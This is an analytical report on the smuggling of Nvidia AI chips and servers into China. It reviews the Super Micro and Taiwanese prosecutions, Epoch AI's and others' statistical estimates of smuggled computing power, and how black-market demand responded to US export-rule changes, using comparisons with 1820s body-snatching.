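Super Micro is not a defendant. In August 2026 it said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme and that it was working with investigators (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The Justice Department says the defendants deceived the company's compliance staff. If that is right, a member of Super Micro's own board took its checks seriously enough to evade them.

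### An Nvidia manager and 130 servers

In the far smaller Taiwanese case, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people on 24 August 2026, including an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang (not alleged to be related to Steven Chang) and two of Super Micro's local employees. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which spells the manager's name Zhang, calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports.

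Eight of the nine face charges of breach of trust and forgery over the exports, according to the Liberty Times. The ninth faces a charge over money allegedly siphoned from a distributor. The case is therefore about false documents and employees betraying their employers.

According to Focus Taiwan, the plan began with two defendants surnamed Chen at Flying Tiger Technology. The company had got onto Nvidia's list of approved buyers, though prosecutors have not disclosed how. In February 2025 the Chens allegedly set out to resell servers for profit. They found a buyer and by July were planning to export 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers. The paperwork involved Chief Telecom, which did not have enough electricity or bandwidth to run that many. Prosecutors say the defendants hid this and had the Nvidia manager ask his employer to approve the order.

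ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 of the 130 servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and 8 through Japan and then Hong Kong. The other 56 are still in Taiwan after a failed attempt to export them. If each server holds the usual eight chips, and a B300 counts for about as much as a B200, the 74 servers amount to nearly 1,500 H100-equivalents, about twice the size at which the November 2026 rule on rented computing starts to apply.

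The defendants made more than NT$680 million, according to *高階AI晶片外流中國！台籍資深經理被收押 輝達被爆曾求助台灣官員* from the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網. That is about NT$9 million, or roughly $300,000, for each server that arrived. A profit of that size would exceed the price of one of Lui's servers. It would explain why the defendants might risk the five-year maximum sentence that prosecutors want for four of them, including the Nvidia manager.

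### Nvidia's checks and its response

Nvidia and Super Micro had rules that should have stopped the Taiwanese order. Focus Taiwan reports that buyers must be on Nvidia's approved list, may not resell, and must document who will use the servers and for what. For orders of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians from both companies must also visit the site and verify the intended use.

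The order was for 130 servers, sixteen times that threshold, and a technician should notice a shortage of electricity on a visit. The rules covered the situation, so if the charges are true, the failure lay with the people applying them. Prosecutors describe the Nvidia manager as the "key figure" who authorised the release of the B300s, a claim no court has yet tested.

Nvidia's spokesperson said the company would help the Taiwanese authorities resolve the allegations quickly. 三立新聞網 also relayed foreign press reports in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately raised its concerns with Taiwanese politicians and officials. The Keelung prosecutors said they knew of no such approach. Super Micro said its cooperation with the authorities had led to the arrests of its two former employees.

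Nvidia gave a more combative answer in March 2026, after the charges over the Thailand route. It told CRN that the case proved its checks worked, because the would-be smugglers had failed them and "did not receive GPUs from us". (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip Nvidia makes.) This is evidence that the checks turn some buyers away. But Nvidia's chips often reach customers inside other firms' servers, so the smugglers could still have obtained them without buying from Nvidia. The case also reveals little about the smugglers Nvidia fails to catch.

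Nvidia is not a defendant in the Super Micro case. EconoTimes reported that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who would report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board. This would make the officer more independent of the sales staff, which matters if the Taiwanese prosecutors are right about how the order was approved.

### Sextons, workhouse masters and server companies

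Like the sextons who helped the resurrectionists, managers at chip and server companies can sell access that outsiders would struggle to get. They know how their company approves orders and may be able to vouch for a doubtful customer.

Alfred Feist, the workhouse master, is a closer match for Company-1. He lawfully possessed the body and used paperwork to divert it to another use, as Company-1 allegedly did with its servers. The deceptions also look similar, since Feist's mourners followed someone else's coffin and Super Micro's auditors allegedly counted dummy servers. But Feist's appeal judges decided that the law allowed what he had done, while shipping the servers to China without a licence was illegal regardless of the paperwork.

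The insiders' motives also differ. A churchyard gained nothing when its sexton took a bribe, so its managers had good reason to dismiss him. Prosecutors say that Liaw and the others acted "to drive sales and generate revenues", and a server maker earns money from a sale to a smuggler, at least until the authorities find out. Its sales staff therefore have a reason to accept a doubtful customer, while its compliance staff have a reason to refuse. Guy's Hospital was in a similar position when it paid Feist for his certificates, since asking him hard questions might have reduced its supply of bodies.

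### The customers in China

American prosecutors have said much more about the sellers than about the buyers. The Justice Department's announcement of the Super Micro charges names no Chinese customer and does not identify Company-1. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reported in May that Company-1 is based in Bangkok and plays a central part in Thailand's national AI effort. It also named the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of several suspected end customers.

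Bloomberg attributed this to people familiar with the matter, which is weaker evidence than a plea or a sworn statement, and the suspicion about Alibaba is not among the charges. But a respectable role in a national AI programme would explain how one company could order $2.5 billion worth of servers without the seller finding it absurd. Such a company may also lawfully run many of its servers in its own country, which makes it harder to tell from its purchases alone how many went elsewhere.

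Anatomists who bought stolen bodies had reason to fear prosecution after the Lancaster verdict of 1828, but American agents cannot arrest managers in China, where buying a controlled chip is legal. Nearly all the legal risk therefore falls on brokers, exporters and insiders, and buyers do not face the pressure that Prieger and Kulick analysed.

### How much the cases can prove

The largest cases measure different things, so their totals do not belong in one sum.

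| Case | Goods | Amount | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | H100 and H200 chips | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Hsu and his company have pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan face charges |
| Super Micro, New York | Servers with restricted Nvidia chips | About $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted in April and May 2025 | Sun has pleaded guilty; Liaw denies the charges; Chang is at large |
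| EarthMade, Los Angeles | Servers with Nvidia components | More than $300 million | Lui faces three charges |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 B300 servers | 74 allegedly reached China | Nine people face charges |

The largest dollar figures add up to almost $3 billion. Using the $510 million figure for Super Micro instead lowers the total to about $970 million, which still includes chips that Hsu and his associates tried and failed to export. The larger total is too high if Company-1 kept many of its servers, and the smaller is too low if, as prosecutors say, it also diverted servers in other months.

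Neither total measures the whole trade, because prosecutors can bring a case only if the smuggling is discovered and they have enough evidence and, usually, a suspect they can arrest. The cases therefore over-represent people in the United States and Taiwan and companies that kept records. A network that bought servers from a distributor in Southeast Asia and paid for them there would give American prosecutors few people to arrest. The cases are good evidence that smugglers have used Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, but they do not show what share of the trade passes through each country.

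Indictments are also slow to appear. The last payments to EarthMade that Kovar mentions were in October 2024, nearly two years before Lui's indictment, and the Super Micro scheme had been running for more than two years when prosecutors unsealed the indictment in that case. Charges filed in 2026 therefore mostly describe the trade of 2023 to 2025, and a rise in charges may mean only that investigators have caught up with old shipments.

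The evidence is strongest on how the networks operate. The chip trade's nearest equivalent to Joseph Naples's diary is a set of encrypted messages in which the Super Micro defendants, Company-1's executives and the brokers allegedly discussed how many servers to order and where in China to send them. If Liaw's case goes to trial, both sides will be able to argue over the messages in open court.

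## Statistical estimates of how many chips are smuggled

Court cases identify only some of the chips that reached China. Analysts have to estimate the rest, because Chinese AI companies do not report how many chips they use. Parliament's Select Committee had an easier task in 1828, because London's anatomy schools told it how many bodies they used, and almost none of those came from executed criminals.

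Epoch AI made the most detailed estimate in April 2026. Its central estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch AI calculated the total in two ways. It added up known diversions from the lawful supply chain and corrected for undetected ones, and it also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. The two results should roughly agree because nearly every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold. Neither method covers rented computing.

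### Adding up the known cases

The study lists 12 cases, ranging from a college student with six A100s to Super Micro. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro, with about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, with about 111,000, make up nearly 90% of the H100-equivalent total.

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. It had imported at least 136,000 of them by November 2025, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. The list includes the other 50,000 as diverted or missing. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and a gap in an audit is much weaker evidence of smuggling than a guilty plea.

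For Super Micro, the list includes all $2.5 billion of Company-1's purchases, not just the fifth that prosecutors specifically say went to China. Epoch AI points out that, according to the indictment, Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and "most" of them went to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, adds that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has a few hundred. These are good reasons to count far more than a fifth of the purchases, but not to count all of them.

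The study then makes two corrections. Some allegations are false or exaggerated, so it assumes a reporting accuracy of about 80%. Much smuggling also goes unnoticed, so it divides by a detection rate, the share of illicit trade that authorities or journalists ever discover. The simplest version of the sum is

total = listed cases × accuracy / detection rate

The first step gives 282,000 × 0.8 = 225,600. The answer then depends almost entirely on the detection rate.

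| Detection rate | H100-equivalents smuggled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,256,000 |
| 25% | 902,400 |
| 60% | 376,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 |

At 80% the two corrections cancel out and the total is the same as the list.

Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of about 25%, but gives the range as 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note. The discrepancy doesn't affect the median, but it changes the cautious end of the simple estimate, which is 376,000 at a 60% detection rate and 282,000 at 80%. It would help to know which range the simulation used.

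Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. The 25% figure draws on estimates for other offences, mainly tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI argues that these are better guides than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves financial fraud, and because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. The Super Micro charges, which covered two years of purchases, fit that argument. But a tax office can estimate how much evasion it misses by auditing known taxpayers at random. Nobody audits chip buyers at random, so a detection rate of 10% would be hard to distinguish from one of 40%.

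### What a Monte Carlo simulation does

The study uses a Monte Carlo simulation rather than a single detection rate, which lets it account for several uncertain numbers at once. The computer picks a random value for each number, choosing likely values more often, then calculates and records the total. It repeats this many thousands of times with new values.

In an invented example, the computer first picks 150,000 H100-equivalents for the known cases, an accuracy of 90% and a detection rate of 40%, which gives a total of 337,500. It next picks 240,000, 75% and 12%, which gives 1.5 million. After enough rounds, the analyst sorts the totals from lowest to highest. The middle total is the median, and cutting off the lowest and highest 5% leaves the 90% range.

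This range comes from what the analysts thought plausible, unlike an opinion poll's margin of error, which comes from the size of its sample. Running the simulation more times does not make its inputs more accurate, so if the true detection rate is 3%, even a million runs will not reveal it.

The simulation gives a median of about 530,000 for this route, well below the 902,400 in the table, mainly because the listed total uses the highest plausible figure for both big cases. In the simulation, the diverted Super Micro servers are worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, and Megaspeed's diverted chips number between zero and 50,000. Using the midpoint of each range cuts the listed total from 282,000 to about 191,000, and the same calculation at 25% then gives about 610,000. The rest of the gap would close if a typical run of the simulation counted about a quarter of Megaspeed's missing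 chips instead of half.

### Counting sellers in China

The second method starts from newspaper investigations of the market inside China. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The following month The New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Many sellers had a few dozen chips, but one described a single order for 2,000.

From reports like these, Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers were active in 2024 and that each handled between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, gives about 118,000 chips. The low ends give fewer than 8,000 and the high ends 1.8 million. Epoch AI also assumes that only about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers, because some companies arrange their own imports. Dividing 118,000 by 0.82 raises the estimate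 to 144,000.

The assumptions for 2025 are looser still. There were fewer reports on the number of sellers, so the study widens the range to 20 to 200. It also allows for much larger sellers during the months when the H20 was banned. Over both years, this method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Some reporters will have approached sellers as potential customers, and sellers have reasons to exaggerate their stock to customers. The method also counts some chips twice if brokers sell to each other. But it may miss a seller who supplies one large company, since that seller has no need to advertise and may never meet a journalist.

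### Combining the two answers

The study combines the routes by averaging a draw from each, giving more weight to the known diversions. The result of 660,000 is higher than the plain average of the two medians, 615,000, because both distributions have a long upper tail. For example, averaging a typical draw of 500,000 with a high one of 2 million gives 1.25 million, 750,000 above the typical draw. Averaging it with a low one of 200,000 gives 350,000, only 150,000 below.

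Averaging also narrows the range, because a high draw from one route is often paired with a low draw from the other. That is reasonable if both routes are noisy measurements of the same total, but less reasonable if one is simply wrong. Someone who thought each route equally likely to be the right one would get a range of roughly 200,000 to 2 million instead of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The study describes a total above 300,000 as almost certain, but its range leaves about a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000.

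### The share of China's computing capacity

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total. The listed cases involve 282,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China imported lawfully or made itself, so lawful imports and domestic production come to roughly 1.2 million. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents makes the smuggled share 35%. The share is 19% at the bottom of the range and 57% at the top.

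These shares leave out rented computing, which may be the largest source of all. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese companies have the use of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 |
| Lawful imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |

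In ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled chips are 16% of China's AI computing, or 25% if rented computing is left out. Adding the same amount of rented computing to Epoch AI's figures would reduce the smuggled share from a third to less than a quarter. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together are probably almost half of China's AI computing, and in ChinaTalk's figures they are slightly more than half.

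Counting in H100-equivalents also understates how useful some chips are for running models, because it measures raw arithmetic, which matters most for training. The H20 has only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running trained models. China lawfully bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips are therefore probably a smaller share of China's capacity to run models than of its capacity to train them.

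Smuggled chips may also provide less computing power than their specifications suggest. Nvidia does not service them, and it is unclear how well other engineers can keep a large cluster of them running.

### Why the earlier estimates agree

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range in which the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its simulation includes two kinds of smuggler: shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and working cloud companies that buy in bulk and send some of the chips on to China.

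CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, and a Chinese start-up founder had independently guessed that the country held more than that. CNAS calls the listings patchy and probably unreliable, so they are weaker support for the estimate than they appear. Sellers can advertise chips they don't yet have or that another seller is also advertising.

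ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure of 140,000 chips from CNAS and ran its own simulation for 2025, which gave 312,000. (Epoch AI dates ChinaTalk's work to April 2025, but the work discusses the Super Micro charges of March 2026.) ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100-equivalent, but about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older A100s, so Epoch AI converts the CNAS figure to 103,000 H100-equivalents. With that correction, ChinaTalk's total would fall from 452,000 to 415,000.

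| Median, in H100-equivalents | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (as converted) | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | no estimate | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | no estimate | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The last column does not add up exactly, because the median of a sum is not generally the sum of the medians. Epoch AI's totals are higher mainly because it assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest chips. The estimates of the number of chips are closer, at 466,000 for Epoch AI over the two years and 378,000 for the other two combined.

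The three estimates are the same size, but this does little to confirm them because the analysts did not work from separate evidence. ChinaTalk's 2024 figure is the CNAS figure. Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS ranges for the number of sellers and their volumes, and thanked analysts from both other projects for their comments. CNAS and Epoch AI relied on the same 2024 newspaper stories, including reports of orders worth $103 million and $120 million. If those stories are misleading about the size of the market, all three estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

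A single case can also change the estimate substantially. Including the Super Micro charges raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000. A companion article on ChinaTalk worked backwards from the computing that Chinese models need and also arrived at a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The two writers compared their work only after finishing, which makes the agreement stronger evidence. But it hardly tests the smuggling figure, because smuggled chips are only a sixth of the total. Doubling them would bring the total to 3.3 million, well within ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

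### New evidence since April 2026

The Megaspeed entry has become more doubtful. Nvidia says it has identified "substantially" all of the missing chips after visiting more warehouses, but Grunewald notes that it has not said how many it found there. Without Megaspeed, the list falls to about 171,000 H100-equivalents, and the simple sum at a 25% detection rate falls from 902,400 to about 547,000. The study's own median would drop by less, because the study had already discounted the case heavily.

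A possible new case is evidence in the other direction. Grunewald, who helped write the CNAS estimate, relays a report in The Information that a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report relies on two people who know the executive. Some of these chips may be the same ones Megaspeed bought.

If the report is right, adding those 240,000 chips to the list and repeating the calculation with the same detection rate would be a mistake. With 80% accuracy and 25% detection, each chip added to the list raises the total by 3.2, so this case alone would add 768,000. But the correction for undetected smuggling already covers cases like this one. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips includes about 309,000 beyond the 157,000 listed, which is more than the whole case. After a discovery this large, the assumed detection rate should therefore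 rise along with the number of listed chips.

Trade statistics provide a way to check these estimates without relying on informants or indictments. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, another Epoch AI analysis, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Super Micro case's ratio of chips to dollars, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Because this covers only one country, it fits a total of several hundred thousand better than a total of a few tens of thousands.

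Such gaps also have innocent causes. In *No Red Flags*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain that China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears differently in each country's trade data. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Their evidence for smuggling is the average price of servers from Malaysia and Indonesia, which was $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary servers.

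Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. If a server with eight B200-class chips costs $400,000, that would be about 550,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all of 2025. This chip count is too high if many of the servers were ordinary, and too low if other chips entered under false descriptions, as in the Houston case.

The same firm's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China, excluding those Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, which assumes one kilowatt each. If cooling and the rest of the server doubled the power needed per chip, the number would be 750,000. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate, because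 SemiAnalysis sells the database behind it, and the estimate also covers most of another year of smuggling. It is still a reason to take the upper half of Epoch AI's range seriously.

The low figures are harder to defend. Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, but the company has an obvious interest in saying so. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that two senior Biden officials put the number of banned chips in China closer to 25,000. That may have been a fair guess while they were in office, before most of the Super Micro shipments. It cannot be right for the end of 2025 if even half of those servers reached China, because they alone held about 40,000 chips.

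Counting only documented cases gives a much smaller number. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in Chinese university contracts over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. Those shipments are worth about 0.5 per cent of Company-1's purchases. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, and the comparison with Company-1 suggests how much of it a search of public records can miss.

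### Policy at each end of the range

If the true figure is near 290,000, investigators already know about most of the smuggling, and prosecuting the known networks would deal with much of the problem. Rented computing would then deserve more attention than smuggled chips, since ChinaTalk's estimate for it is more than three times as large.

If 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled, smuggling has supplied more of the computing inside China than lawful imports and domestic factories combined, and most of the networks are unknown. Prosecutions two years later would do little to stop smuggling on that scale. There would be a stronger case for checks on every shipment, such as the licences that the Bureau of Industry and Security now requires for five countries with a high risk of diversion. The export controls would still have had some use. China would have had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents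 on its own soil, roughly an eighth of the world's stock, and might well have bought more without the controls.

The range matters just as much for decisions about lawful sales. Suppose Washington had licensed the sale of 500,000 H200s to China in 2025, each worth one H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggling that year is 189,000 to about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. At the low end, more than 300,000 of the licensed chips would have added to China's computing power, even if the rest had replaced every smuggled chip. At the high end, the licensed chips might have replaced a large share of the smuggled ones and added almost nothing to the total.

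Better information would therefore be worth paying for whether the lowest or the highest estimate is right. CNAS wanted American intelligence agencies to make chip smuggling a priority, and it wanted the government to reward whistleblowers and raise the Bureau's budget from $191 million to $313 million. It calculated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases, while the Bureau had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

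## Before-and-after evidence: how chip buyers responded when the rules changed

If a shortage of lawful chips drives smuggling, smuggling should rise when Washington tightens its rules and fall when it relaxes them. Washington has tightened them twice and relaxed them twice since the spring of 2025. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December it agreed to sales of the much stronger H200, and in November 2026 it restricted the renting of chips in other countries.

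These rule changes are the closest thing the chip trade has to an experiment, but their effects are hard to measure. Nobody counts smuggled chips month by month, so the evidence consists mostly of newspaper investigations and sellers' asking prices. Buyers may also have been reacting to other changes, because better chips kept coming out, prosecutors were breaking up smuggling networks, and the Chinese government was changing its own import rules.

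### The H20 ban

Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and April 2025, according to Epoch AI. That April, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement that was in effect a ban. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China over roughly the next three months (also reported in Ars Technica, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, 2025).

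The "after" in that headline does not establish that the ban caused the smuggling. The total for the months of the ban is evidence of a rise only if the total for the months before was lower. Epoch AI puts the Financial Times's billion dollars at about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. Its median estimate of smuggling in the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese companies could still buy H20s, works out at about 52,000 H100-equivalents. These figures give no sign of a sudden jump, though they are not strictly comparable, because the first covers only sales that reporters heard about and the second includes an allowance for undetected smuggling.

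Epoch AI estimates that smuggling grew in 2025, partly because of changes in export controls. However, its model allows for the largest sellers handling chips at a rate of up to 40,000 a year during the ban, compared with about 12,000 at other times. Epoch raised this limit to account for one seller, Gate of the Era, which reportedly sold nearly $400 million worth of chips in those months. Some of the estimated growth therefore comes from an assumption about the ban's effect, so it can't be used as evidence of that effect.

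Another approach is to compare the smuggled chips with the lost supply. If Chinese companies had kept buying H20s at their average rate over the previous 15 months or so, they would have bought about 300,000 in three months, for $3.6 billion. Those chips would have had the arithmetic power of about 44,000 H100s, the same as the 24,000 smuggled chips. The match is probably a coincidence. The H20's strength is running models, and the smuggled chips could not have replaced 300,000 H20s for that purpose. Smugglers would have sold many of their chips even without the ban.

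### The arrival of newer chips

About 55% of the smuggled chips in the Financial Times investigation were B200s, which Nvidia had only recently begun to ship in large numbers. A B200 has roughly 17 times the arithmetic power of an H20, so a Chinese laboratory could have wanted B200s even if it could still buy H20s.

The dates in the Super Micro case also suggest that the ban was only part of the cause. At least $510 million worth of servers in the case allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Servers take time to order, build and ship, so the smugglers had probably arranged many of these before the H20 rule. Epoch AI cannot tell how many of these servers are included in the Financial Times's $1 billion figure. If all of them are, about half of that billion may have had little to do with the ban.

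Epoch AI's annual figures can be used to roughly separate growth in the number of smuggled chips from improvements in their quality. Its median estimate rises by two-thirds, from 169,000 smuggled chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. Measured in H100-equivalents, the estimate triples, because the average smuggled chip became about 80% more powerful. Newer models therefore contributed more to the growth in smuggled computing power than the extra chips did.

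The November 2023 tightening is also hard to interpret. Late that year, CNAS thought smuggling was still fairly small, and the estimates for 2024 are well above 100,000 chips. But Nvidia also made many more H100s in 2024, so smugglers had more to divert and Chinese companies had more reason to want them.

### The July reversal

The best evidence that the H20 ban increased smuggling is Epoch AI's report that demand for black-market chips seemed to fall when Washington lifted the ban in July 2025. The theory predicts such a fall if lawful and smuggled chips compete. The opposite happened with ivory after the announcement of a legal sale.

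Quartz, however, argued that month that the black market had made the debate over exports "largely academic". That goes too far if buyers really did hold back. But they may only have been postponing purchases until they knew what they would be allowed to buy.

Resumed H20 sales should have shown whether lawful chips would replace smuggled ones, but the Chinese government restricted imports of the H20 and the sales did not resume. A recovery in black-market demand after that would have been good evidence that the prospect of lawful chips had displaced smuggling. Epoch AI says it is unclear whether demand recovered.

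Overall, the ban probably increased smuggling, but nobody can say by how much. It certainly did not create the trade.

### Permission to sell the H200

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, so it looked like a much stronger competitor to smuggled chips. The charge should not have deterred buyers. Even if Nvidia passed all of it on, the price would rise by a third, while resellers of smuggled chips were charging markups of 50% to 100%.

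The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule set conditions for exporting chips (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer has to screen its own customers so that prohibited users cannot log in to the chips. An independent laboratory has to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the exporter has to list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

Sales were slow to start. On 24 February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy them, reportedly including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. None had received any, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

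In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told a House committee that exports so far were "minimal". By then more firms had won approval, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE. Kessler's remark covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

The first sizeable deliveries came in August. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the 100,000 H200s that Washington had cleared each of them to buy, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The figures are approximate because they come from two people who spoke to the Financial Times. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that at the end of August Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China. In November Beijing was reportedly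 still hesitant about H200s, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

Twenty thousand H200s are about 4% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled in 2025. Even if every one had replaced a smuggled chip, the drop in smuggling would have been far too small to detect in such uncertain estimates. Hardly any lawful sales took place, so the H200 episode cannot show that lawful sales fail to displace smuggling.

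### Why permission did not enlarge the supply

A lawful sale needs the consent of Washington, Beijing and the buyer, so the legal supply is limited to what the most reluctant of the three will accept. Washington's limit for ByteDance and Tencent is 200,000 chips in total, and by August Beijing had let in about a tenth of that. Washington could have doubled its limit without increasing the supply on the mainland.

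Beijing wants to keep a market for Chinese chipmakers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing decides on imports case by case, and that most of the chips the United States allows each company to buy must stay outside the mainland. Chinese regulators have said companies may ship H200s to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. A data centre there could serve engineers in Beijing over a network, but *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Hong Kong cannot power the chips.

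The Anatomy Act had a similar weakness outside London, where some workhouses chose not to release bodies even though buyers were eager for them. With the H200, the supplier is eager to sell, but the buyers' own government holds them back from buying.

Some buyers also want a better chip than the one on offer. In China in June 2026, old A100 servers sold for up to $82,000 each, and Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) sold for about twice their usual price. If the A100 and Blackwell servers each held eight chips, buyers were paying at most $33,000 per H100-equivalent for the A100s and about $55,000 for Blackwell. Newer chips can be worth the extra cost because they use less electricity for the same work and are easier to connect into large clusters. A licensed H200 would compete closely with smuggled H100s and H200s but less closely with smuggled B300s.

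Before 1832, anatomists had no such reason to prefer an illicit body, because a fresh corpse from a workhouse was as useful as one from a grave and probably in better condition.

Buyers also have to trust that the lawful supply will last. The H20's legal status changed twice within about four months. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July 2026 that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip", as AsiaOne reported. A company that expects the rules to change at the next summit has good reason to keep in contact with its smuggler. The 1832 Anatomy Act, by contrast, stayed in force for generations, so a London school could safely stop dealing with resurrectionists.

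### Black-market prices in 2026

Prices rose steeply after Washington gave permission for the H200. The June prices in the table come from *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) and *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (2026), and the early November price comes from *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The September and late November prices come from a Washington Post investigation summarised in *NEW* (Shalev, 2026). The same article quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who said that a server with eight of the chips cost $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. The last column uses the midpoint of that range for the B300.

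| Date in 2026 | Goods | Price in China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | A100 servers about five years old | Up to $82,000 | Three times the earlier price |
| June | Blackwell chips | Not given | About twice the usual price |
| Late September | B300 server | $2 million | 3.6 times the American price |
| Early November | B300 server | $2.8 million | 5.1 times |
| Late November | B300 server | $3 million to $3.4 million | 5.5 to 6.2 times |

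These are mostly asking prices, so a vendor who asks $3.4 million may settle for less. But different reporters found the same trend. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, also puts the November markup at five to six times. The smuggling premium on one server rose from about $1.45 million to about $2.65 million in two months.

James links the June price increase to a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. Buyers who could not get new chips bid up the price of old ones and adapted gaming cards. The crackdown and the freeze limited what reached China, so the quantity smuggled probably fell as the price rose.

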